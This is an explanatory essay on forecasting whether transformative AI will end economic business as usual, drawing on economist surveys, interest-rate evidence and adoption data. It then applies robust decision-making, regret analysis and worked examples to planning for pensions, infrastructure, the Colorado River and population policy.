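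None of these events necessarily coincides with the end of business as usual. High costs, slow adoption or regulation could still limit AGI's use, and even if it replaced most office workers, construction, care and farming might limit how fast total output can grow. Business as usual could also end sooner, because AI that was poor at many jobs but excellent at AI research might transform the economy before any panel agreed that AGI existed.

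How much this matters depends on how likely explosive growth is once AGI exists. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2024 and estimated the chance at about 50% by 2100, provided that AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Multiplying this by the panel's 80% chance of AGI gives 40%, which is generous because the panel's definition of AGI doesn't require it to do physical work. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave growth above 15% a less than 4% chance.

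### What economists expect if AI succeeds

A recent survey asked about growth directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Everyone forecast the US economy as they actually expected it to develop, and then again under three assumptions about AI in 2030:

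- Slow: AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid: it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that took years takes months or days.

An ability counted only if the AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists assigned a probability of 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

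| Group | As they expect it | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| People working on AI | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

So the median economist believes that if machines better than people at most tasks were available from 2030, they would add one percentage point to growth two decades later. No group's median is near 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, notes that the extra growth would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast, which is about how much it has grown since 2016.

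The economists most often attributed their caution to the time new technologies take to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips. The electricity comparison is consistent with the timing of their forecasts. If factories again needed forty years to adapt, the main gains from AI available in 2030 would arrive around 2070, long after the latest date the survey covered.

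These numbers warrant some caution. Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than the full group of economists the team had targeted, although reweighting made little difference to the results. The team also showed participants historical data before they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the past.

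Economists disagree with one another much more than is apparent from the medians. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreements about AI's economic effects are mostly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the spread in the economists' long-run forecasts came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If they are right, another year of rising AI test scores will not bring the forecasts much closer together.

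Trends other than growth could also break. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Participation was that low before women entered paid work in large numbers, and wealth was that concentrated before the Second World War. But the economists' pooled forecasts imply about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45%, which has no modern precedent. Health could change more than either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, a difference that would barely show up in growth statistics.

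### What interest rates reveal

Surveys cost their participants nothing if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices should therefore contain information about transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to be dead have less reason to save too. Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise in both cases. In the standard formula, the yearly real rate is approximately

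ρ + η × g + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one point to either figure.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. An investor who believes others are underestimating it can bet against long-term bonds, and would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, even if transformative AI had not yet arrived.

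Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason to expect an even larger effect on interest rates. In his model, AI takes over work, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. This makes ordinary rates harder to reconcile with a general belief that transformative AI is close. But the size of the effect depends on how closely control of AI follows wealth, which nobody knows.

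The test is much better at ruling out near-certainty than at ruling out a moderate chance. Imagine a bond that pays out in 30 years, and a probability p that by then an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to its owner, whether because everyone is immensely rich or because everyone is dead. A lender should count only the remaining 1 − p of the payment. This adds about

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / 30

to the yearly rate. A 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. A 20% chance adds only 0.7 points, and rates move by that much for many other reasons. CBO (2026) expects both short-term and long-term rates to stay above their average of the past decade, and puts this down to higher federal debt and faster productivity growth. Even if investors had begun to take transformative AI seriously, it would be difficult to separate their belief from the deficit.

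Other expectations can also mask a rise in interest rates. If investors see some chance of a long stagnation, they will save more in case they end up poor, which pushes rates down. Suppose they give a 20% chance to the bond becoming worthless and a 10% chance to consumption being half of what it would otherwise have been. With η at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much in the poorer world, so the yearly rate rises by about 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.7.

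Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of what people already buy makes an extra dollar less valuable, as the formula assumes. But if growth brought new goods, such as a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a life, people might want to save for them, and rates could fall.

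People facing a risk of extinction may also not behave as the formula requires. Someone who sees a 20% chance of disaster might plan only for the 80% chance that their savings will still matter. In theory, they should still want more interest, because saving means giving up spending now for a payment that may never come. Whether real savers do is an empirical question, and it matters less for explosive growth, because they would live to benefit from it.

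Low interest rates in 2023 were decent evidence that investors put the probability of transformative AI within 30 years below 50%. They provided little evidence about whether investors, or anyone else, should have put it at 15%.

### Capability, adoption and output

Current data can support either continuity or transformative AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would have risen about fourfold between November 2025 and July 2026. Over the same eight months, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% to 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

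The length of tasks AI can complete and the share of firms using it are not really comparable. Task length has no upper limit, though METR warns that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The share of firms cannot pass 100%, and a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated its back office. Comparing AI adoption with that of other technologies is more useful. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of firms that use them to firms that don't grows at a steady rate. A rise from 18% to 22% of firms increases that ratio by 28%. If that continued every eight months, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029 and nine-tenths by about 2035, which would be fast for a new technology but not a break from the usual pattern.

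Growth and productivity look ordinary so far. According to Karger and colleagues, US output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Their baseline for 2025 is annual growth of 1.9% in output per hour and 1.0% in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and machines don't explain. The internet boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to total factor productivity growth, and the economists expect AI to add roughly half as much by 2030.

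The effect should appear first in software, where the results are mixed. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Something other than writing code seems to be limiting the number of finished products. If the limit is testing or deciding what to build, better AI might take over that work too, but it won't help if the limit is how much software people want to download.

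Someone who expects continuity would have predicted most of this, but so would many people who expect a transformation, because they think output will respond late and then quickly. An observation that both sides expect should not change anyone's mind. The table lists some measures on which their predictions differ, or soon will.

| Measure | If business as usual continues | If a transformation is under way |
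|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Rises | Rises |
| Firms using AI | Follow an S-curve over ten years or more | Adopt much faster once AI can install itself |
| Finished software | Grows far more slowly than coding activity | Catches up with coding activity |
| Output per hour | Grows by 2% to 3% a year | Grows by over 4% and keeps accelerating |
| Adults in the labour force | Drift down towards 58% by 2050 | Fall well below 55% |
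| Time between advances in AI | Stays similar despite AI doing more of the research | Shortens as AI does more of the research |

The table includes task length because it is the most frequently quoted measure and the least useful for distinguishing continuity from transformation. AI could progress rapidly on this measure and still be adopted slowly, as the economists' answers about the rapid scenario show. A prolonged stall would be more informative, since most routes to transformation require further progress.

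Total output is also a poor guide, because its growth varies so much anyway. In the economists' pooled forecasts for 2025–2029, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 0.7% to 4.6% a year, compared with 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. Suppose someone started from the economists' 14% probability for the rapid scenario, had no evidence about AI except the growth figures, and treated both distributions as bell-shaped. Five years of growth at 5% would raise that probability to only about 30%. Growth of 3.3%, the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario, would lower it to 11%, because that scenario's wider distribution puts less probability on any result near the middle.

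Output per hour in the industries that use AI most would provide stronger evidence, and provide it sooner. Several years of growth above 4% there, not explained by large job losses elsewhere, would be hard to reconcile with the economists' view. The transformation view would be equally hard to defend if AI is doing most programming and customer service by 2030 and growth in these industries is still 2%.

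### Combining the two views

A forecaster who finds both views credible can use both. Suppose she gives a 40% credence to a model in which AI transforms the economy, with a 60% chance of a break by 2060. She gives the other 60% to a continuity model, in which the chance of a break from any cause is 5%. Her overall probability is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27

The transformation model contributes 24 of these 27 percentage points. Cutting the continuity model's 5% to 2% would lower the total by less than two points, while moving ten points of credence from one model to the other would change it by 5.5 points. Her time is therefore better spent asking how far to trust the transformation model than refining the continuity model's estimate. Both models must also forecast the same event, because the sum is meaningless if one forecasts AGI and the other forecasts growth above 15%.

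New evidence changes a forecaster's credence in each model as well as her forecast. Suppose she gives the transformation model 40% credence, then observes something three times as likely under it as under the continuity model, such as finished software catching up with coding activity. Her credence in the transformation model rises to 67%, and the chance of a break rises to 42%. Years without a break lower both figures. If each model assumes a constant annual risk of a break from 2026 to 2060 and none has happened by 2043, her credence in the transformation model should have fallen to 30%, and the chance of a break in the remaining 17 years is about 13%.

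This calculation averages probabilities, whereas most surveys report medians, and the choice matters most for extreme outcomes. If eight forecasters out of ten give explosive growth a 1% chance and two give it 60%, the median is 1% and the average is about 13%. The gap was smaller in the survey of economists. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the median of their 90th-percentile growth forecasts was 7.0%, while the 90th percentile of their pooled distribution was 8.4%. Karger and colleagues use the median for their main results because individual estimates are noisy and they expect it to be more accurate. But the median can also hide the views of a minority who may have thought hardest about extreme outcomes, so both measures are useful to a reader interested in breaks from past trends.

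Averaging across scenarios also misleads when a forecaster applies it to growth. Suppose business as usual means 2% annual growth until 2060, and a break means 2% until 2050 and 30% after that. The economy in 2060 would be twice its present size under business as usual and 22 times its present size with a break. With a 27% chance of a break, the average is 7.4 times, which is what steady growth of 6% a year from now on would produce. Steady 6% growth is very unlikely under either model, and growth figures for 2035 would show that forecast to be wrong, because both models have 2% growth that year.

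The average can also look reassuringly normal. Suppose the 27% were split evenly between an explosion, with growth of 30% in 2060, and a collapse, with output shrinking by 10% that year, and that the economy otherwise grew by 2%. Average growth in 2060 would be 4.2%, almost exactly the US rate during the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973, even though the economy would not grow at that rate in any of the three scenarios.

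## What happens to a decision when continuity is left out?

A forecaster can assign probabilities to several futures, but a government has to choose how to spend one budget. Suppose officials have three plans for a long-term investment fund. Plan A improves the economy as it is now, plan B prepares for a transformation by AI, and plan C does some of each. The benefits in the table are invented.

| Plan | Benefit if continuity holds | Benefit if a transformation comes |
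|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

The officials choose B if they leave continuity out and A if they leave transformation out. They don't choose C in either case, because it isn't the best plan in any single future.

Probabilities give C a chance. If p is the probability of continuity, the expected benefits are

- A: 10p
- B: 8 − 6p
- C: 5 + 2p

A is best when p is above 62.5%, B when it is below 37.5%, and C in between.

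The harm from leaving continuity out therefore depends on how likely continuity is. The forecaster who combined two models gave a break a 27% chance and continuity 73%. At those odds, A is worth 7.3, C about 6.5 and B about 3.6. Officials who agree with her but choose B because their scenarios left out continuity lose half the benefit they could have expected. If continuity has only a 30% chance, they lose nothing by leaving it out, since B is the best plan anyway.

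### Regret

The officials may not trust any value of p. They can instead ask how much each plan could make them wish they had chosen differently. Following the statistician L. J. Savage, Lempert and colleagues define the regret of a plan in a given future as

(benefit of the best plan in that future) − (benefit of the chosen plan)

| Plan | Regret if continuity holds | Regret if a transformation comes | Maximum regret |
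|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C has the smallest maximum regret, so a cautious official could choose it without estimating p. Lempert and colleagues also use relative regret, which divides the loss by the best possible result, because losing $100 matters more when the best possible result was $200 than when it was $1 million. C also has the smallest maximum relative regret, at 37.5%, compared with 80% for B and 100% for A.

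If continuity has a 90% chance, the expected benefit is 9 for A and 6.8 for C, so the official gives up 2.2 by choosing C to protect against the worst case.

Minimising the maximum regret can also give unlikely futures far too much influence, as Savage recognised. If we add a future with a one-in-a-million chance, in which A yields 10, B yields 3 and C yields nothing, C's maximum regret rises to 10. The rule now rejects C in favour of A or B, though hardly anyone would think such an unlikely future a sensible reason to change plans.

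### Propose, test, revise

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making partly to avoid such results. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Analysts propose a plan, simulate it in many futures, find those where its regret is high, and revise the plan to handle them. They repeat this until the remaining failures seem tolerable or they run out of time. Lempert (2019) stresses in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

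In the example, the officials could start with C and notice that it loses 3 in both futures because it commits money before they know which one is coming. They might then design plan D, which begins like A but holds a reserve and switches to B if warning signs appear, such as several years of very fast growth in output per hour. If D yields 9 under continuity and 7 in a transformation, its regret is 1 in each.

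D fails if the transformation comes too quickly for anyone to switch. If its benefit is then 1, its regret is 7, while C's is still 3. The officials now only have to argue about how much warning they would get, rather than everything that might happen this century. If continuity has a 50% chance, D has a higher expected benefit than C unless more than two-thirds of the possible transformations are too fast.

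Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a much larger problem: how quickly the world should reduce pollution per unit of output. Their simple model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South, and they judged plans by several measures of human welfare.

1. "Slight Speed-Up" reduced pollution per unit of output by an extra percentage point a year. It failed in many futures for anyone who cared about the environment or the South, and no other fixed increase did acceptably everywhere.
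2. "No Increase" set a target, in effect that pollution should stop growing. In its worst future, cutting pollution in the South was so expensive that the target wrecked the region's economy. On a welfare index that includes the environment, the plan scored −7, while the best plan for that future scored 6.
3. "Safety Valve" kept the target but relaxed it if the cost exceeded 1% of output in either region. It did well in nearly every future. In its worst, unchecked pollution led to epidemics in the South, and it scored −10 when the best available plan scored −2.

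The team then brought in probabilities. Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. The best alternative in those 51 enforced looser targets regardless of cost. For that alternative to have the lower expected regret overall, each of the 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Together, the 51 would then have a little under a fifth of the total probability. A minister can judge whether the danger is that great without assessing the other 2,227 futures.

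### The Colorado River

Water managers in the American West have used the same method for real decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, began exploring it for a 2012 study of the river's supply and demand, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The method suits the river because the drought has been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand vary widely, and the people who depend on the water want different things from it.

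Later work on the river showed that the definition of robustness matters as much as the number of futures. Researchers examined rules for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, when the water runs low. When they fixed performance requirements in advance and used a single measure of robustness, some of the rules they chose led to severe shortages that the measure had missed. They then compared several measures, revised their requirements as they learned each rule's trade-offs, and settled on four rules they considered robust.

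### Do probabilities come back in?

Critics can object that a method meant to avoid probabilities only hides them in the choice of futures. Suppose plan A is better under continuity and plan B is better under transformation. If an analyst tests both plans in eight versions of continuity and two of transformation, A is best in 80% of the tests. If those numbers are reversed, B is best in 80%. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds therefore gives each future a weight, just as listing outcomes does for a forecaster.

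The Bureau of Reclamation has prepared new sets of possible Colorado River flows that account for climate change, for use in developing the rules that will govern Lake Mead and Lake Powell after 2026. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) reports that they differ significantly from those used for the 2007 rules and the 2019 drought plan, and that projections will look bleaker as a result. The same rule could therefore fail the new tests after passing the older ones.

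Lempert and colleagues made such choices too. They discarded more than half of their original sample because those futures implied populations they considered implausible, which is a judgement about probability. They also suggest that average growth over the century is unlikely to exceed 4% a year, and the futures they map go only a little beyond that rate. If growth were 2% in every other year, a century averaging 4% could include only about eight years of growth at 30%. So even a set of more than two thousand futures can leave out explosive growth almost entirely.

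The objection is right, but the method is still useful. Lempert and colleagues accept that people must eventually judge how likely the dangerous futures are. They postpone that judgement until few such futures remain, and then say what someone would have to believe to reject the plan. If they had sampled the troublesome region twice as densely, they would have found about 102 failures, and each would have needed to be only five times as likely as the other futures. The total probability required would still have been a little under a fifth, so the total is the more useful number to give a minister.

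They also argue that leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one, because analysts can later examine and remove a suspicious future but cannot examine one they never generated. This counts against leaving out continuity as well as transformation. The argument assumes that someone does remove the impossible futures, which matters because even one of them can overturn a choice based on maximum regret.

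### Futures that make no difference

A decision-maker can leave out a future in which every plan has the same value. Suppose the officials also consider a collapse in which each of the original three plans is worth 1. They can ignore it when choosing between the plans, even if it is the most likely outcome. With a 70% chance of collapse, 20% of continuity and 10% of transformation, A has an expected value of 2.7, C 2.6 and B 1.9. If the collapse is left out, the chance of continuity becomes two-thirds and the plans rank in the same order.

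This works only if the choice also leaves the probability of the collapse unchanged. Suppose the probability of a collapse is 30% under plan A and 10% under plan C, and continuity has 70% of the remaining probability in each case. A is then worth 5.2 and C about 5.9. If collapse had been equally likely under both, A would have been better. A future in which everyone fares equally badly can therefore be the most important one for people who can prevent it.

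Low probability alone does not justify dropping a future. Suppose a transformation has a 1% chance, but A would then lose 400 instead of yielding nothing. A's expected benefit falls to 5.9, while C's is about 7. A future's weight in the decision is its probability multiplied by the difference the choice makes in it. A planner can ignore a future if that product is small compared with those for other futures, but must estimate both factors at least roughly to know this.

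The test also depends on which options are available. If the officials could build food stores that would help survivors, the collapse would become relevant again. Anyone who excludes a future this way should state which decision they are considering, and reconsider the exclusion when someone proposes a new option.

### Population after 2100

Scott Alexander's essay *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022) shows how easily people confuse low probability with irrelevance. In the standard projections he starts with, world population keeps rising until a little after 2100 and then takes centuries to fall below its 2022 level, if it ever does. Some countries shrink much sooner. By 2100, China falls from 1.4 billion people to 800 million, and Japan from 125 million to 70 million.

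He then says his real argument is that "2100 is not a real year". If nothing else kills us first, he expects a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless. It would probably involve AI or, failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence. He gives a 5–10% chance that neither happens, and doesn't think much about that "weird sliver of probability space".

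Excluding business-as-usual futures because they are improbable doesn't settle what to do about birth rates. If a singularity would make today's birth rates irrelevant, as Alexander thinks, then this decision depends only on the unlikely futures without one, because those are the futures in which a policy on births could matter in 2100.

Alexander's credence still affects how much such a policy is worth. Suppose it costs 1 and would bring a benefit of 15 by 2100 if no singularity occurs. If the probability of that is 5% to 10%, the expected benefit is between 0.75 and 1.5, so the policy is barely worth its cost, if at all. At the 67% that Gott's rule gives for another century of modern growth, the expected benefit is about 10. Alexander's dismissal is reasonable for someone who shares his confidence about AI, but it rests mostly on that confidence and very little on demography.

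The argument also doesn't cover earlier effects. A child born in 2026 could be working by the late 2040s, and ageing countries will have to pay pensions in the meantime. Alexander concedes that people will probably have to retire later. He adds that it is odd to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by technology, and that "you really have to choose one or the other". That is broadly true within a single future, but a pensions minister who doesn't know which future is coming has reason to prepare for both, for example by making the retirement age easy to change in either direction.

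An appendix extends current trends past 2100. Amish families have about seven children each, and their population doubles every 20 years. If that continued, the United States in 2250 would have about 450 million Amish, 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million other people. Constant birth rates would therefore produce a country that few people would call business as usual.

### Saving and building

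Many people have wondered whether to save for retirement if AI may soon make everyone rich or kill everyone. Suppose that giving up $1,000 today buys $2,000 worth of goods in 30 years, that a dollar's worth of goods is equally useful at both dates, and that savings will be worthless to their owner after a transformation. Saving is then worthwhile if the chance of continuity is above 50%. The chance of a transformation affects this decision because the saver gives up the $1,000 whether or not one happens, but it doesn't affect the choice between two pension funds that would both be worthless after one.

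The assumption that savings lose their value is weak. AI could instead drive down wages while the owners of capital grow rich, as in Maresca's model. Savings would then matter more than they do under continuity, especially to someone whose only other income comes from work. Wrongly counting on a transformation is also a worse mistake than saving needlessly, because it may leave a person poor at 75 with no way to earn the money back, rather than having missed some holidays. Both points favour saving, even for someone who thinks a transformation is more likely than not.

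Forecasters usually look ahead only as far as they can predict with some confidence, but Lempert and colleagues argue that planners should look as far ahead as today's actions will have effects. That is a few years for many financial investments, but it can be decades or even centuries for infrastructure such as roads, dams and buildings. The planners of a bridge therefore have to consider the late twenty-first century, even if nobody can foresee it.

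A bridge built to last 80 years would provide about 39 years of use on average if there were a 2% chance each year that a transformation would make it useless, and about 77 if the chance were 0.1%. Leaving aside interest, a bridge that repays its cost after 30 years of use is worth building in both cases, while one that takes 60 is worth building only in the second. A transformation might not make infrastructure useless, though. People might still want to cross the river, and a power line could be worth far more in an economy run by AI. Engineers can also follow plan D by building foundations strong enough for a wider bridge and deciding about the extra lanes later.

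### Investors who count only the futures that pay

The investor Peter Thiel examined the opposite exclusion, leaving out catastrophe, in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay the Hoover Institution published in 2008. He considers futures in which capitalism fails, either because humanity destroys itself or because wars and crises push rich countries into fascism or anarchy. No investment pays in those futures, and even gold in a locked chest is worthless if there is nothing left to buy. A fund manager may therefore see no profit in thinking about nuclear war, because there would be no funds to manage afterwards.

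Thiel gives the example of a share that will be worth $100 if globalisation succeeds, which he supposes has a one in ten chance. In theory the share is worth $10. But it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive, so he asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, and perhaps anything up to $100. He suggests this reasoning may help explain the extreme prices of internet shares in 1999.

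The reasoning is sound for someone who must hold either the share or cash. Both are worthless if globalisation fails, so those futures don't affect the choice, and the share is better at any price below $100. But people can also spend their money. Someone who pays $60 for the share gives up $60 worth of enjoyment now for an expected $10 later. If many investors saw a 90% chance of ruin, they would probably save less, which would lower the price of shares and bonds alike. Chow and colleagues use the same logic to argue that a risk of extinction should raise interest rates. The high prices Thiel describes therefore depend on investors feeling that they have no alternative.

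Thiel describes tens of millions of Americans who were approaching retirement without enough savings and gambled on the housing boom. If they were going to be destitute anyway, they would lose little in a crash and could plan as though house prices would rise. This reasoning holds only if every bad outcome is about equally bad. Someone who owns a modest home outright, for example, has a lot to lose by borrowing against it.

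When private investors leave a possible future out of their decisions, other people can bear the losses, as insurance against global catastrophe shows. Thiel points out that in any world where investors survive, companies that sell this insurance are likely to keep much of the premium, whether or not they priced the risk correctly. After a very large disaster, the government would probably rescue them or cancel the policies, and after a still larger one nobody might be left to claim. The company can leave that last case out of its accounts because it makes no difference to shareholders, even though it matters a great deal to everyone else. Governments, unlike most fund managers, can affect how likely it is.

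Thiel warns that this narrowing of the horizon cannot "be the last word". His optimistic investor, who leaves out the catastrophes, also leaves out business as usual, because Thiel thinks globalisation is so far from any stable state that there will be either much more or much less of it. He adds that investors who ignore the danger will underestimate how strange the century will be if all goes well.

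### How many people should plan for each future?

A society can plan for several futures at once. Karnofsky proposes that some people try to improve the world on the assumption that growth stays steady, while others think about stagnation, explosion or collapse, and whether anyone can influence which of them happens. In 2021 he judged that attention was "far out of balance", with almost all news and analysis assuming business as usual.

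Dividing the work can be worse than a compromise. If the officials split their fund equally between plans A and B, and the benefits are proportional to the money, they get 6 under continuity and 4 in a transformation, which is worse than plan C in both cases. The case for dividing the work depends on diminishing returns, since the tenth person to study a neglected future will probably learn more than the ten-thousandth person to study a familiar one.

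Suppose that 100 analysts must be divided between two possible futures, and that the value of the work on each grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. If the probability of continuity is 73% and that of a break is 27%, the best division in this simple model is 88 analysts on continuity and 12 on the break. If good preparation matters three times as much in a break, 55 should work on the break. So Karnofsky can be right that too few people plan for the end of business as usual even if business as usual is likely to last.

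Karnofsky offered his judgement as an impression and did not count articles or analysts, so it is hard to test. For news and commentary about AI, it is clearly less true in 2026 than in 2021. The British government has published its "Take-Off" scenario, economists have forecast growth under rapid AI progress, and news agencies report when a company stops training its newest models for safety reasons. Karnofsky now prepares for highly advanced AI at Anthropic, where he helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

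Long-range official planning has changed much less. CBO's projections run to 2056 and include only a small boost from AI, and the growth projections behind the social cost of carbon run to 2300 but rule out sustained explosive growth. Governments use such projections to judge whether debts are affordable and which climate policies are worth their cost. A finance ministry can follow AI news closely and still be unprepared for a year in which income tax raises half of what it expected.

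Some organisations may have the opposite imbalance. One founded to prepare for transformative AI has little reason to employ someone to plan for a 20-year stall in progress, although that person might be worth more to it than another expert on rapid take-off. The new interest in AI has brought less attention to stagnation and collapse, the other possibilities on Karnofsky's list. A pension system that can survive several decades without growth would be useful in a stagnant world, and people can design one without an opinion about when AGI will arrive.
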